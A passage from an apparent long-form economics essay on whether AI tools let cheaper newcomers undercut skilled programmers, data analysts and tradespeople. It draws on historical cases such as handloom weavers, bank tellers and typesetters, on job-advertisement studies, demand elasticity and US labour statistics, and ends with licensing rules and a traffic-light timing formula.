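| Inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

In 1980, inventory clerks earned more than accounting clerks. By 2018, they earned about a third less than accounting clerks, although the number of inventory clerks had almost tripled. Someone who looked only at employment would have wrongly concluded that inventory clerks had done better.

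Other causes probably contributed. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that companies may have needed fewer accounting clerks because each one got more done. Online shopping created a lot of warehouse work, which by itself should have raised inventory clerks' pay. Their pay fell instead, which suggests that the number of people able to do the job grew even faster than the work did, though weaker unions may also have held pay down.

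Two well-chosen occupations can't establish a general rule, so Autor and Thompson also compared official descriptions of the tasks in 303 American occupations in 1977 and 2018. They treated rare words that belong to one field, such as "conduit", as a sign that a task requires expertise. This method alone would count mopping as expert work, so they corrected it with a list of 3,000 words that American children know by about the age of ten.

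When the expertise an occupation required rose by one standard deviation, which is somewhat less than the gap in expertise between proofreaders and electricians, its pay rose by about 18%. An increase a tenth that size was associated with about 5% fewer jobs over a decade, compared with other occupations. But changes in expertise explained less than 4% of the differences in pay growth, so they were one of many influences.

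A stricter test gave a weaker result for employment. Autor and Thompson calculated how each occupation's required expertise would have changed if computers had taken over all its routine tasks in 1977. Pay moved as their model predicts, but employment did so clearly only after they dropped four occupations, including telephone operators and textile machine operators. They dropped them because the model assumes people always keep some of an occupation's tasks, and these jobs had almost disappeared. That is a fair reason to leave them out of a test of this model, but jobs that almost disappeared are still relevant to a programmer worried about AI.

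The pay figures also don't show whether existing workers earned less. An occupation's average pay falls if newcomers earn less than the people already there, even if nobody takes a pay cut. Autor and Thompson found signs that existing workers' pay changed as well, but couldn't confidently separate the two effects.

The effect of automation can reverse within one occupation. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) point out that Amazon's software first removed most of the thinking from warehouse work, and that its robots may now remove much of the lifting and carrying. That could leave fewer jobs, but more technical and better-paid ones.

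### Weavers, cab drivers and nurse practitioners

The best-known case of cheaper workers displacing skilled ones is weaving in Britain during the Industrial Revolution. Factories divided craftsmen's work into simple steps that machines and untrained people could do. Autor notes that skilled artisans were almost all adult men who had served long apprenticeships, while early factories employed many children and unmarried women. Power-loom workers earned half as much as the weavers they replaced, according to Steele and Cruz. Autor thinks the Luddites, the textile workers who rose up against the machines, had good reason to be afraid. Productivity surged, but working-class living standards took five decades to start rising.

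Easy entry into the trade lowered British handloom weavers' pay before power looms replaced them. Mechanised spinning had made yarn cheap, which increased the demand for weaving, and many newcomers took up the work because plain cotton cloth was quick to learn to weave by hand. In 1813 Britain had roughly 2,400 power looms and 200,000 handloom weavers in cotton. The number of handloom weavers was still growing around 1820, when they earned far less than they had fifteen years before.

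A weaver couldn't afford a factory, whereas a programmer can subscribe to the same AI that newcomers use. The AI lets her keep up with their output, just as rollers let painters keep up with amateurs. But it doesn't protect her old rate of pay if the newcomers' work is as good as hers.

London's black-cab drivers are a closer match for the column in which AI builds the model. They spend years memorising the city's streets, and Autor says phone navigation has made that expertise obsolete. The remaining work is mostly driving, which millions of people can do.

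The best evidence on pay comes from American cities, which Uber entered at different times. Thor Berger, Chinchih Chen and Carl Benedikt Frey used those differences in *Drivers of Disruption?* (2018) to estimate Uber's effect on conventional taxi drivers. Their earnings fell by about 10%, but their employment didn't fall. We would expect this when new drivers enter the market, and job counts alone would not have shown the drop in earnings.

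It is unclear how much of the loss came from navigation apps. Uber also gave passengers an easier way to find a car, set its own fares and, in many places, avoided the limits on the number of taxis. Most American taxi drivers never had to memorise a city as London's drivers did, so navigation apps had less expertise to replace.

Nurse practitioners are an example of newcomers who gained a great deal from more demanding work. They are American registered nurses who also have a master's degree that qualifies them to diagnose patients, interpret tests and prescribe drugs, which only doctors used to do. Their number nearly tripled between 2011 and 2022, to about 224,000, and their median pay in 2022 was $125,900.

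Autor gives most of the credit to new institutions. In the early 1960s, nurses and doctors who saw a growing shortage of primary care physicians created the nurse practitioner occupation. They had to set up training programmes and certification, and change the rules on medical practice despite opposition from the American Medical Association, the doctors' main lobby group. Electronic patient records later helped nurse practitioners make faster and better decisions, but the software didn't qualify anyone to prescribe. Autor doesn't report what happened to doctors' pay. Doctors may have lost little because they were already in short supply.

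Nurses needed a master's degree and a change in the law to enter primary care. Selling sales forecasts requires neither, so newcomers with AI could enter data analysis much faster and with much less training. Nurse practitioners are good evidence for Autor's hope that AI will let people with some foundational expertise do more, but they provide little evidence of what happens when people with almost no expertise start selling data analysis.

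### Job advertisements since ChatGPT

Autor and Thompson expect AI to raise senior programmers' pay and lower juniors' pay. Routine coding is a supporting task for senior engineers, so a tool that does it leaves them more time to design systems. Junior engineers are paid mostly for their ability to write that code. Autor and Thompson think junior employment might still grow, as people who know what they want to build but lack deep technical skills enter the field.

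The broadest test so far covers hundreds of millions of job advertisements in 39 countries. Bouke Klein Teeselink and Daniel Carey compared advertisements from before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, according to King's College London's *Study identifies key elements which determine impact of AI on jobs* (2026). Pay rose where AI could do the simpler parts of a job, such as a human resources specialist's paperwork, though Steele and Cruz describe the rise as slight. Pay fell where AI could do the expert parts, as with junior software engineers.

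The results for pay fit the model well, but those for jobs are less clear. Job advertisements fell by 6.1% on average in occupations where AI could do many of the tasks, though an influx of newcomers might be expected to increase hiring in at least some of those occupations. But newcomers who sell directly to customers aren't hired through advertisements, so the data could leave out much of the entry that matters to freelancers. The study also measures what AI could do in each occupation, which may differ from how employers used it.

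The *Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2026), by the consultancy PwC, draws on the same method. It estimates that AI lowers the expertise required in about half of advertised jobs worldwide and raises it in about a quarter. PwC puts IT system administrators in the first group. Some administrators would probably disagree, since those in an earlier study said that adjusting AI's work took expertise.

PwC's *AI's surprising impact on job creation and wages* (2026) reports that the jobs requiring more expertise are now growing faster, which is harder to reconcile with the example of the clerks. Demand for that work may be rising quickly enough to outweigh the shortage of qualified people. Companies may also advertise repeatedly for jobs they struggle to fill, which would make those jobs look more numerous than they are.

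*Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found much larger effects on pay, using almost 5 million job advertisements from 2018 to 2024. Five AI models rated how exposed each of 1,605 occupations was to AI, and the study used these ratings to calculate each neighbourhood's exposure from the jobs advertised there in 2018. Because those advertisements appeared four years before ChatGPT's release, AI could not have influenced which neighbourhoods counted as exposed.

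They then applied difference in differences, the method from the discount example, to advertised pay in 1,383 neighbourhoods. After 2022, pay fell by 13 to 14% relative to less exposed neighbourhoods for each additional standard deviation of exposure. The estimate barely changed when He and colleagues allowed for the government's crackdown on technology companies, the recovery from the pandemic and the property slump. More and less exposed neighbourhoods had followed similar paths in the two years before 2022, so this comparison passed the check that the discount example failed.

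The estimated loss was largest in 2023, at 17.5%, which is odd because OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in mainland China and the Chinese technology company Baidu opened its chatbot to the general public only that August. By 2024, when far more people were using AI, the estimated loss had shrunk to about 10% and could have been due to chance. He and colleagues suggest that workers had begun to adjust. Another possibility is that something else affected the same neighbourhoods in 2023.

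The study is also weak evidence that less-trained workers were the cause. He and colleagues argue that AI lowered the skill needed for coding and analysis, and that too many educated workers were competing in the same districts. Their most direct tests of both explanations gave results in the predicted direction, but chance could easily have produced them. The share of high-skill jobs also rose in the most exposed neighbourhoods. If employers had been filling these jobs with less-trained people, they would presumably have asked for less education. Too many graduates competing for the same work would also lower pay, even without competition from less-trained workers.

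### Could a novice with a coding agent replace a data scientist?

A coding agent is an AI system that writes a program, runs it, reads the error messages and fixes the mistakes. In *LLMs Already Outperform Data Scientists*, a former data scientist says that with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a 40-hour-a-week job from 2023 would have taken under ten hours a week, including meetings and emails. Most of that job was writing code to clean data and build reports. The essay concludes that someone much less skilled, with the same agent, could often do better than the person now in the job.

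According to the essay, good data scientists used to differ from bad ones largely in their tolerance for tedium, meaning the patience to read documentation, hunt for errors and write clean code. An agent can do all of this easily. Data science projects also tend to be small, often with only one person working on them, so an agent avoids many of the difficulties of a large company's software. On this account, employers keep their data scientists only because they haven't yet worked out what the tools can do.

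A trained data scientist estimated the saving of 30 hours. The estimate shows that a skilled worker would need less time, which threatens jobs if demand doesn't grow, but not that an unskilled worker could take over. In the BCG experiment, a more direct test of that, consultants with GPT-4 came close to data scientists at cleaning data but not at prediction. In *AI and jobs*, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern across the research they reviewed. Novices tended to gain most on simple tasks, which over 70% of the experiments had used, and results for complex tasks were mixed.

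One reply is that someone has to check the agent's work, which takes the skill the agent is supposed to replace. The essay offers some evidence for this. Its author asks for sources and reads them, writes many more tests than before, and distrusts results that look too good. A colleague newer to AI told ChatGPT that a program had failed but didn't think to paste in the error message.

The reply is only partly right, because checking an analysis and writing its code require different knowledge. The experienced marketing director in the discount example could question the figures without knowing how to program. A novice probably couldn't, and more tests wouldn't help, because tests check the code and not the choice of customers.

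Trained analysts' pay may fall even where only they can do the checking. Suppose AI builds the models in the forecasting example, and a trained analyst needs ten minutes to check each one. The 100 analysts can check 600 forecasts an hour, as many as the 300 newcomers can prepare. Customers would buy that many at about $15 each, or $9,000 in total. The newcomers won't work for less than the $20 an hour they can earn elsewhere, which comes to $6,000. That leaves at most $3,000 for the analysts, or $30 an hour each, which is 40% less than they earned before.

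In Autor and Thompson's model, each worker does every task that remains in the job, so this arrangement can't occur. Separating checking from the other tasks may also not work in practice, because an analyst who didn't prepare the data may need much longer than ten minutes to find what is wrong with it. If each check took half an hour, the 100 analysts could approve only 200 forecasts an hour and would be scarce again.

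Customers may also buy forecasts that no one has checked. A shop owner who can't judge an analysis sees two convincing reports, one a third the price of the other. The economist George Akerlof showed in 1970 how sellers of good used cars lose out when buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones, because buyers won't pay extra for quality they can't see. Even if the novice's forecast is worse, the data scientist could lose the sale unless she can show the owner how her past forecasts turned out.

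## When cheaper work leads to more of it

In the forecasting example, the analysts whose data AI cleaned earned more only because customers bought many more forecasts at the lower price. People who expect AI to leave skilled workers better off often predict that real customers will respond similarly. Noahpinion's *Will AI take away the coding jobs?*, for instance, argues that AI tools could increase the number of coders because demand for their work will grow. Whether that happens depends on how much more customers buy and who does the extra work.

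### Ten hours of work cut to six

The *price elasticity of demand* is the percentage rise in the quantity bought for each one percent fall in price. Suppose a job takes 10 hours and costs $100, and a new tool cuts it to 6 hours and $60. For every job that customers used to buy, the trade now has this much work:

| Elasticity | Jobs bought | Hours worked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.29 | 7.7 |
| 1 | 1.67 | 10 |
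| 1.5 | 2.15 | 12.9 |

The number of jobs is 100/60 raised to the power of the elasticity, and each job takes 6 hours. The economist James Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, derives the general rule that if prices fall in step with the labour needed, each 1% rise in output per hour changes total hours worked by (elasticity − 1)%. The tool therefore increases total hours if the elasticity is above 1 and reduces them if it is below 1.

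At an elasticity of 0.5, customers spend about $77 for every $100 they used to spend. They can spend the other $23 on something else, and del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out that employment may then grow in other industries. That is good for the economy, but a programmer has to change occupation to benefit.

The calculation assumes that customers get the whole saving. If professionals charge $80 for the six hours instead of $60, an elasticity of 1.5 gives only 8.4 hours of work. Hourly pay rises from $10 to $13.33, so the trade earns more in total while employing fewer people. Hours also fall to 8.4 if professionals pass on the whole saving but labour was only half of the customer's bill, because the bill then falls by 20% instead of 40%. The second case applies to a plumber who installs an expensive boiler, but not to a programmer, whose bill is nearly all labour.

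It also assumes that the trade does all the added work. Even at an elasticity of 1.5, the trade has less work than before if amateurs, newcomers or AI agents take about a quarter of the jobs. Demand for software can therefore rise without raising demand for programmers.

Lower prices probably increase demand for some jobs within a trade more than others. A house needs one electrical panel, and few owners would buy a second because panels had become 40% cheaper. But owners might add outdoor lighting or a car charger if those became cheaper. A company could probably use many more dashboards than it has, though its managers will look at only a limited number.

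Evidence from individual companies can make demand look more responsive to lower prices than it is. The Dispatch reports research by the economist Dimitris Papanikolaou and others, who found that earlier generations of AI had small effects on jobs. The tools made workers more efficient and perhaps even redundant, but the companies that used them grew and hired more people. But a company that cuts its prices first can grow by taking customers from its rivals, even if customers as a group buy hardly any more. Researchers have to count the rivals' workers too to learn what happens to a trade as a whole.

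### Cloth, steel and cars

Bessen studied whole industries over as much as two centuries. During the nineteenth century, output per hour in American cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold, but consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so making the cloth took more than three times as much labour. Steel and car manufacturing also had decades when output per worker and employment both rose quickly.

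Later, productivity grew faster than consumption. Between 1958 and 2011, the number of production workers in the American cotton and synthetic weaving industry fell from over 300,000 to 16,000, and in primary steel it fell from over 500,000 to 100,000. Imports caused some of the losses, especially after the mid-1990s, but Bessen attributes most of them to technology and changing demand. He roughly estimated the price elasticity of demand at the start and end of each industry's records.

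| | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

His explanation draws on the French engineer Jules Dupuit, who observed in 1844 that people value the same material differently for different uses. When stone is expensive, builders use it only where nothing else will do. As it gets cheaper, they also use it in place of brick, and then to pave roads. Similarly, a family will pay a lot for its first set of clothes but will buy curtains only when cloth is cheap. Once cloth is cheap enough for nearly every use, people buy little more of it when the price falls further.

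A hypothetical market for dashboards shows the same rise and fall. A hundred companies could each use one dashboard, and what it is worth to each company varies evenly from nothing to $10,000. Freelancers charge $100 an hour, and each improvement in their tools halves the time it takes to build a dashboard.

| Hours per dashboard | Price | Dashboards sold | Total hours of work |
|---|---|---|---|
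| 80 | $8,000 | 20 | 1,600 |
| 40 | $4,000 | 60 | 2,400 |
| 20 | $2,000 | 80 | 1,600 |
| 10 | $1,000 | 90 | 900 |

The first improvement increases the freelancers' work by half. The second removes that gain, and the third leaves them with far less work than they started with. A freelancer who judged by the first improvement would wrongly expect the next two to bring more work.

Bessen points out that where demand is elastic, faster technical progress creates jobs faster, contrary to the common fear of rapid change. In the dashboard market, though, faster progress also brings the decline sooner. American textile workers had more than a century of growth before employment collapsed. If AI cuts the cost of code as much in ten years as the cost of cloth fell over that period, a programmer could see both the boom and the decline in one career.

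Bessen's model closely matches consumption in the three industries, but it can't show where programming or data analysis is on the curve today. New uses could keep demand growing for longer. People have repeatedly found new uses for software, which is the best reason to think it differs from cloth.

Bessen limited his argument to the next ten or twenty years, partly because markets might become saturated and partly because AI might learn to replace workers completely. If a tool does the whole job, more demand for the product creates no work for people. He thought complete automation was unlikely in the near term because it had been so rare. Of 271 occupations in the 1950 census, he found only one, elevator operator, that had disappeared by 2010 largely because of automation. His argument also relied on the AI of the time failing "miserably" at many human tasks, and coding agents have since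 weakened that part of it.

Bessen's figures count jobs in an industry and don't track the people who held them. The power loom made American textile mills grow rapidly after 1814, but a mill job did little to make up for a handloom weaver's loss of his trade. In *Automation and Jobs* (2019), Bessen accepts that even if automation doesn't cause mass unemployment, workers may have to make disruptive moves to new industries and learn new skills.

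### Bank tellers and cash machines

The cash machine is the favourite modern example of a machine that didn't destroy jobs. A branch of Chemical Bank on Long Island installed the first one in the United States in 1969, according to Conversable Economist's *ATMs and a Rising Number of Bank Tellers* (2015). The country had about 100,000 by 1990 and about 400,000 by 2015. Yet University of Michigan's *Automated Teller Machine (ATM)* reports that the number of bank tellers rose from just under 300,000 in 1970 to about 600,000 in 2010.

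The usual explanation is that cash machines made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches. Oks (2026) reports in *Why ATMs didn’t kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did* that a transaction cost a bank 27 cents at a machine and $1.07 with a teller. The average branch went from 21 tellers to about 13. Tellers also spent more of their time selling loans and credit cards, which a cash machine couldn't do.

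The growth in branches only roughly offset the smaller staff at each branch. Oks quotes Autor's figures for 1988 to 2004, when tellers per branch fell by more than a third and the number of urban branches rose by more than 40%. A fall of exactly a third and a rise of exactly 40% would have left 7% fewer tellers. Autor also attributes some of the new branches to deregulation rather than cash machines.

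Much of the growth in teller jobs seems to have come too early for cash machines to have caused it. Fortune (2026) says that teller employment was broadly stable from 1980 to 2010, which would mean that most of the rise since 1970 happened in the 1970s. Oks reports that there were only 31 cash machines per million Americans in 1975, and that Citibank's big push to install them began in 1977. The case is good evidence that a machine can take over much of a job without causing mass layoffs, but weaker evidence that the machine created jobs.

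The number of tellers fell steeply after 2010. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers*, part of the US government's guide to occupations, counts 339,200 jobs in 2025 and projects a further 13% fall by 2035. Oks blames the smartphone, which let customers deposit cheques and move money without visiting a branch. He reports that bank branches per person have fallen by nearly 30% since 2009.

Branch closures can explain only about half of the lost jobs, because the population grew and the number of tellers fell much faster than the number of branches. The remaining branches must therefore employ fewer tellers each. The Bureau expects this decline to continue as improved cash machines issue debit cards and video kiosks let one teller serve customers at several branches.

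Politicians have used the tellers to support opposite conclusions. In 2011 Barack Obama cited the cash machine as an example of technology replacing workers, just before teller employment fell for a different reason. J. D. Vance recently said that America has more tellers now than when the cash machine was created. Oks calls this false, but it is narrowly true by the figures above if the count starts in 1970. That is little comfort, since total American employment has roughly doubled since 1970 and more than two-fifths of teller jobs have gone since 2010.

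Fortune makes the more careful claim that the cash machine threatened mid-career tellers in the 1980s much less than many people had predicted. Those tellers could have worked until retirement. Someone who took the job in 2010 because cash machines had turned out to be harmless had much worse prospects.

### Bookkeepers, accountants and typesetters

The spreadsheet gives the optimists a better case. Before the first popular spreadsheet program, VisiCalc, appeared in 1979, changing one assumption in a financial plan could mean recalculating a whole sheet of figures by hand. A spreadsheet did it in seconds, so clients could repeatedly ask what would happen if interest rates rose or sales fell. In 2015 the radio programme Planet Money reported that America had about 400,000 fewer bookkeeping and accounting clerks than in 1980, but about 600,000 more accountants.

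Spreadsheets were only one cause. The economy also grew, tax and reporting rules became more complicated, and other accounting software took over work that clerks had done. But the direction of the change fits a longer pattern. *Technology and Labor Markets* (Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025) found that technology in the twentieth century consistently increased demand for occupations that required more education and paid more.

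The two occupations together gained 200,000 jobs, but clerks didn't necessarily benefit. Unlike bookkeeping clerks, accountants usually need a degree. In May 2025, accountants and auditors earned $94,750 on average and bookkeeping clerks earned $53,560, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026). Autor and Thompson found that accounting clerks' pay rose, so those who kept their jobs did fairly well. The growth in accounting helped a clerk who lost her job at fifty only if she could afford to retrain and an employer would then hire her.

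James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross used linked census records to follow individual workers between 1920 and 1940, when AT&T replaced many American telephone operators with automatic switches. Young women who entered the labour market afterwards were no less likely to have a job, because offices and restaurants were hiring. But ten years later, the existing operators were more likely than similar women to have stopped working or to be in a lower-paid occupation.

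Typesetters, who arranged type for newspapers and books, lost almost all their work. Their main American union had more than 100,000 members in the 1960s. Computerised photographic typesetting had already replaced much of their work by 1985, when Apple's laser printer and the program PageMaker let people lay out and print a decent page in an ordinary office. Autor lists typesetting among the kinds of expertise that once earned a premium and are now obsolete or automated.

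Graphic designers gained from cheaper layout, and the United States now has roughly a quarter of a million of them. Some typesetters presumably became designers, but design clients didn't pay for a typesetter's speed and accuracy. Design also grew because of the web and advertising, so desktop publishing accounts for only some of the new jobs.

The software also created a new occupation, the desktop publisher, who used it to lay out pages for other people. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 38,000 desktop publishers in 2000 and expected about two-thirds more by 2010, which put the occupation among the fastest-growing in America. In May 2025 it counted 3,350. As the programs became easier to use, writers and designers could lay out their own pages. Workers worried about AI are often advised to master the new tools early. Desktop publishers had done that with layout software, and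 it protected them for a few years.

### Do botched jobs create work?

If jsr6720 is right that professionals will have to finish many of the software projects that amateurs start, demand for professional work will grow because amateurs fail to complete their projects, as well as because prices fall.

The evidence that this already happens is anecdotal. Plumbers and electricians do repair amateurs' mistakes, and many have stories about it. HIRI's survey of shared projects doesn't separate jobs that professionals rescued from jobs they had agreed to share. One example in software is the Bangladeshi developer whose clients get stuck partway. In 2025 the news site 404 Media also interviewed freelancers who were paid to repair AI-written programs. None of this shows how common such work is, or whether it exceeds the work that professionals have lost.

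It would take many failed amateur projects to replace the work programmers lose. Suppose 60 customers who used to pay for 10 hours of programming each now build their own software with AI. Programmers lose 600 hours. If one amateur project in five needs a programmer to fix it, and each fix takes 6 hours, it takes 500 amateur projects to replace those hours, and 440 of them would have to come from people who would never have hired a programmer. If better tools cut the failure rate to one in twenty, it takes 2,000 projects in total.

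Some of those numbers may be realistic, because AI makes a project very cheap to start. But many failed projects will never reach a professional. A homeowner with water coming through the ceiling has to call a plumber, while someone whose hobby app stops working can delete it. A company that depends on a stock system an amateur built is more likely to hire a professional, though it may first ask a newer AI model to repair the code.

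Errors in data analysis are even less likely to lead to paid repairs, since the person who made them often doesn't notice. The manager in the discount example sees no reason to call a data scientist. The same has been true of spreadsheets for decades. Raymond Panko of the University of Hawaii collected audits of spreadsheets in use and found that a large majority contained errors. A few firms specialise in checking spreadsheets, but most companies live with the mistakes.

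Repair work is also a poor replacement for ordinary work if professionals dislike it or can't charge properly for it. A programmer may need longer to understand a stranger's AI-written code than to start again, and a customer who thinks the project is nearly finished may refuse to pay for either.

### Jobs and pay since 2022

Official figures show no general collapse in technical work after ChatGPT appeared, but they do show very different results for occupations that sound alike. The table gives the Bureau of Labor Statistics' employment counts, which include self-employed people, and median pay. The 2024 figures for the two technical occupations come from the Bureau's *Computer Programmers* and *Data Scientists*.

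| | Jobs in 2022 | Jobs in 2024 | Median pay in 2022 | Median pay in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer programmers | 147,400 | 121,200 | $97,800 | $98,670 |
| Data scientists | 168,900 | 245,900 | $103,500 | $112,590 |
| Electricians | 762,600 | 818,700 | $60,240 | $62,350 |
| Plumbers and pipefitters | 482,700 | 504,500 | $60,090 | $62,970 |

Consumer prices rose by about 7% over those two years, so only data scientists' median pay kept up with inflation. Electricians' median pay fell behind even though the number of electricians grew by 7%. New apprentices may explain some of the gap, since they lower the median.

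A newer Bureau of Labor Statistics survey, which leaves out the self-employed, counted 92,230 programmers, 262,440 data scientists and 757,220 electricians in May 2025. The number of data scientists had risen 64% from 159,630 in the same survey three years earlier. Median pay for programmers was $100,390 in 2025, according to the University of Central Arkansas' *Computer and Information Technology Occupations*, which reproduces the Bureau's figures.

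The fall among programmers is less alarming than it looks because the Bureau defines the occupation narrowly. Its "programmers" mostly turn other people's designs into code, while "software developers" design the software. The number of developers on payrolls rose from 1,534,790 in May 2022 to 1,687,890 in May 2025, an increase far larger than the total number of programmers. Their average pay rose by 11%, roughly in line with prices. The Dispatch reports that median pay in 2023 was $132,270 for developers and $99,700 for programmers.

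Software developers and programmers resemble the accountants and the bookkeepers. The Bureau expects AI to automate repetitive programming and developers to take over some of the more skilled programming. A programmer who can design software may just get a new title, but the growth in developer jobs will do little for one who can't. Job totals can also hide a fall in entry-level hiring.

AI cannot have started the decline in programmers' employment. In FRED's *Employed full time* series, which comes from a household survey that counts more people as programmers, full-time employment fell from 689,000 in 2000 to 485,000 in 2007. Likely causes are the end of the dot-com boom, work sent abroad and changes in job titles. After 2022, technology companies also had reasons besides AI to hire fewer people. The Federal Reserve raised interest rates from near zero to over 5% in little more than a year,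 which made investors less willing to fund unprofitable companies. Many technology companies had also hired heavily during the pandemic, and from 2022 to 2025 a tax rule required them to spread the deduction for software development over several years.

The number of data scientists grew despite the same interest rates, which fits the idea that cheaper analysis leads companies to want more of it. The growth also fits a boom in hiring people to build AI systems, which isn't a response to cheaper analysis. Some of it may be only a change in job titles, since employers have been giving the fashionable title to people they would once have called statisticians or analysts. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know how many analyses companies buy, what they pay for them and how many hours each one takes, none of which is included in counts of workers.

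The counts also lag behind change. The May 2025 survey combines answers from six rounds since November 2022, the month of ChatGPT's release, and all the figures predate the current coding agents. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that the number of data scientists will grow by 34% between 2024 and 2034 and that the number of programmers will fall by 6%. Its *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers* projects 10% growth for that group between 2025 and 2035. Like the forecast for desktop publishers, these are reasonable guesses from past trends.

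Electricians' jobs have grown, but this is weak evidence of whether amateurs threaten a trade, because much of the new demand has come from places where no amateur works. American spending on data-centre construction roughly tripled between 2022 and 2025, and companies also built battery and computer-chip factories with government subsidies. Data centres need a lot of wiring and cooling pipework. Meanwhile, higher interest rates held back house building, which normally employs many electricians and plumbers. AI has probably created work for electricians, but mainly because technology companies need buildings for their computers. If those companies stop building, electricians will lose that work even if few homeowners replace their own fuse boxes.

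## Licences, building codes and liability

Homeowners in most American states may replace the electrical panel in the house they live in, but they may not charge a neighbour to replace his. Licensing laws mostly restrict entry into a trade and leave alone the work people do for themselves. A newcomer needs no licence to sell sales forecasts made with an AI agent.

### What an amateur may legally do

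Anyone may read the electrical code or explain wiring to a friend, but doing the work is restricted. A licence determines who may do it for pay. A permit authorises one particular job and usually requires the owner to let an inspector see the work before anyone closes up the wall. A building code sets out the requirements the inspector checks. If the work fails anyway, the courts can decide who pays.

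An owner exemption removes only the need for a licence. Oregon, for example, lets people wire a home they own if they don't intend to sell or rent it out, but they still need a permit. England has a similar arrangement, while Australian states generally reserve even household wiring for licensed electricians. The usual argument for the exemption is that people may take risks in their own homes. A good reason to keep the permit is that fires spread to the neighbours and the next owner inherits the wiring.

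An inspector can supply some of the judgment that an amateur lacks. In the earlier example of two circuits that share a neutral, connecting both to the same supply overheats the shared wire without tripping a breaker. Since 2008, the model code that most American states adopt has required a single switch that disconnects both circuits. Electricians usually comply by fitting a double breaker, which also puts the circuits on opposite supplies. If the homeowner applied for a permit, an inspector who knows the rule can catch the fault even when the homeowner has never heard of it.

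A customer whose contractor botches a panel can sue, and many states make contractors carry insurance or post a bond so that there is money to pay the claim. Part of the contractor's price therefore pays for someone else to carry the risk. Homeowners who do the job themselves have nobody to sue and depend on their own insurer, which may not pay.

### Why programming and data analysis have few barriers

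American states don't require a licence to sell an ordinary computer program or a sales analysis. Texas began licensing software engineers in 1998, and a national exam followed in 2013. Only 81 people took it in five sittings, and the last sitting was in 2019. Employers evidently saw little need for the qualification.

Governments regulate some software, such as programs that fly aircraft or run medical devices. Regulators mostly examine the product and how the company developed it, and don't license individual programmers. An amateur's code would face the same tests as a professional's, and the cost of passing them probably deters amateurs more than any rule about who may write it.

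Liability is weaker too. Software contracts commonly limit damages to the price paid, so a shop that loses $20,000 because of a freelancer's bad forecast might recover only the $3,000 fee. American courts generally don't let people sue for negligence over purely financial losses unless the parties have a special relationship, and they have mostly refused to treat programmers as professionals who can commit malpractice. New European Union rules, due to apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product whose maker can be liable without being at fault. They cover injuries, property damage and data loss suffered by individuals, so they wouldn't help the shop.

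A lawsuit also requires someone to notice the mistake. The manager who thinks her discount brought in an extra 40 dollars per customer doesn't know she is wrong, and if she did the analysis herself, her company could blame only its own employee. Companies can create the equivalent of a permit by having an expert approve every model, as Blackman and Sipes proposed. That would keep some work with data scientists, but a company can drop its own rule whenever approval takes too long.

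The fourth premise of the reassuring argument is that rules reserve risky work for professionals. This holds fairly well for paid wiring, less well for wiring one's own house, and hardly at all for most data analysis.

### Fewer electricians and more electrocutions

Strict licensing can make wiring worse overall even if it makes electricians better. If a demanding licence reduces the number of electricians and raises their prices, more people will do the work themselves. The table illustrates this with invented numbers for 10,000 wiring jobs.

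| | Loose licensing | Strict licensing |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs done by electricians | 9,000 | 8,000 |
| Dangerous faults per 1,000 of those jobs | 2 | 1 |
| Jobs done by amateurs | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Dangerous faults per 1,000 of those jobs | 20 | 20 |
| **Total dangerous faults** | **38** | **48** |

The strict licence halves electricians' fault rate, but it shifts so many jobs to amateurs that the total number of faults rises by ten. The total would have fallen only if fewer than about 470 extra jobs had gone to amateurs. If AI advice halved the amateurs' fault rate, there would be 28 faults under either system.

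In *Occupational Restrictions and the Quality of Service Received* (1981), the economists Carroll and Gaston looked for this effect by comparing American states. They wanted to know about all the work that households received, including work that no professional did. According to *Does occupational licensing protect the public?*, a summary of the research by the advocacy group Empower Mississippi, electrocutions were more common where licensing reduced the number of electricians. Shops sold more plumbing supplies per house where there were fewer plumbers, which suggests that people were doing their own plumbing.

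The result for electricians is much less direct evidence than people who cite it often imply. Electrocution figures include electricians killed at work and people killed by power lines, farm machinery and faulty appliances, so a death in a state with few electricians may not involve a homeowner doing electrical work. Rural states may also have both fewer electricians per person and more people working near overhead lines, whatever their licensing rules. Any effect today is probably smaller, because safety devices that cut the current almost instantly have since become standard in American kitchens and bathrooms. The plumbing result is better evidence that people switch to DIY, but it doesn't show that they got hurt.

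Later research has looked at injuries among electricians themselves. *Occupational Licensing and Injuries and Death in Construction* (2010) uses government records from 1992 to 2007 to study how state requirements affect injuries and deaths among electricians and plumbers. *Life, limbs, and licensing* also examines whether regulating electricians makes their workplaces safer. This is plausible because health and safety takes up about a tenth of class time in training for an electrician's licence. But these studies concern people at work, so they can't show whether high prices for electricians lead homeowners to electrocute themselves.

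### A formula for traffic lights

Licensing boards have also objected to people who did no physical work on buildings. The laws they enforce define engineering and surveying broadly enough to include calculations and maps. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects the communication of such information as speech, so these cases depend on whether a board is regulating professional conduct or only speech.

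In 2013 Mats Järlström's wife received a ticket from a red-light camera in Oregon. Järlström, who had trained in electrical engineering in Sweden but held no American licence, spent three years studying how long a yellow light should last. The usual formula gives a driver one second to react, plus the time it takes to cover the braking distance at full speed. If *v* is the car's speed and *a* is a comfortable rate of braking, the total is 1 + *v*/2*a* seconds. At 30 miles per hour (44 feet per second), with braking at 10 feet per second per second, that is 3.2 seconds.

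The formula assumes that a driver who is too close to stop will carry straight on. A driver who is turning has to slow down first and so takes longer to reach the junction. If *u* is the speed of the turn, the yellow light needs to last 1 + (*v* − *u*/2)/*a* seconds. For a turn at 15 miles per hour, that is 4.3 seconds. The light was a second too short, so a careful driver could enter on red.

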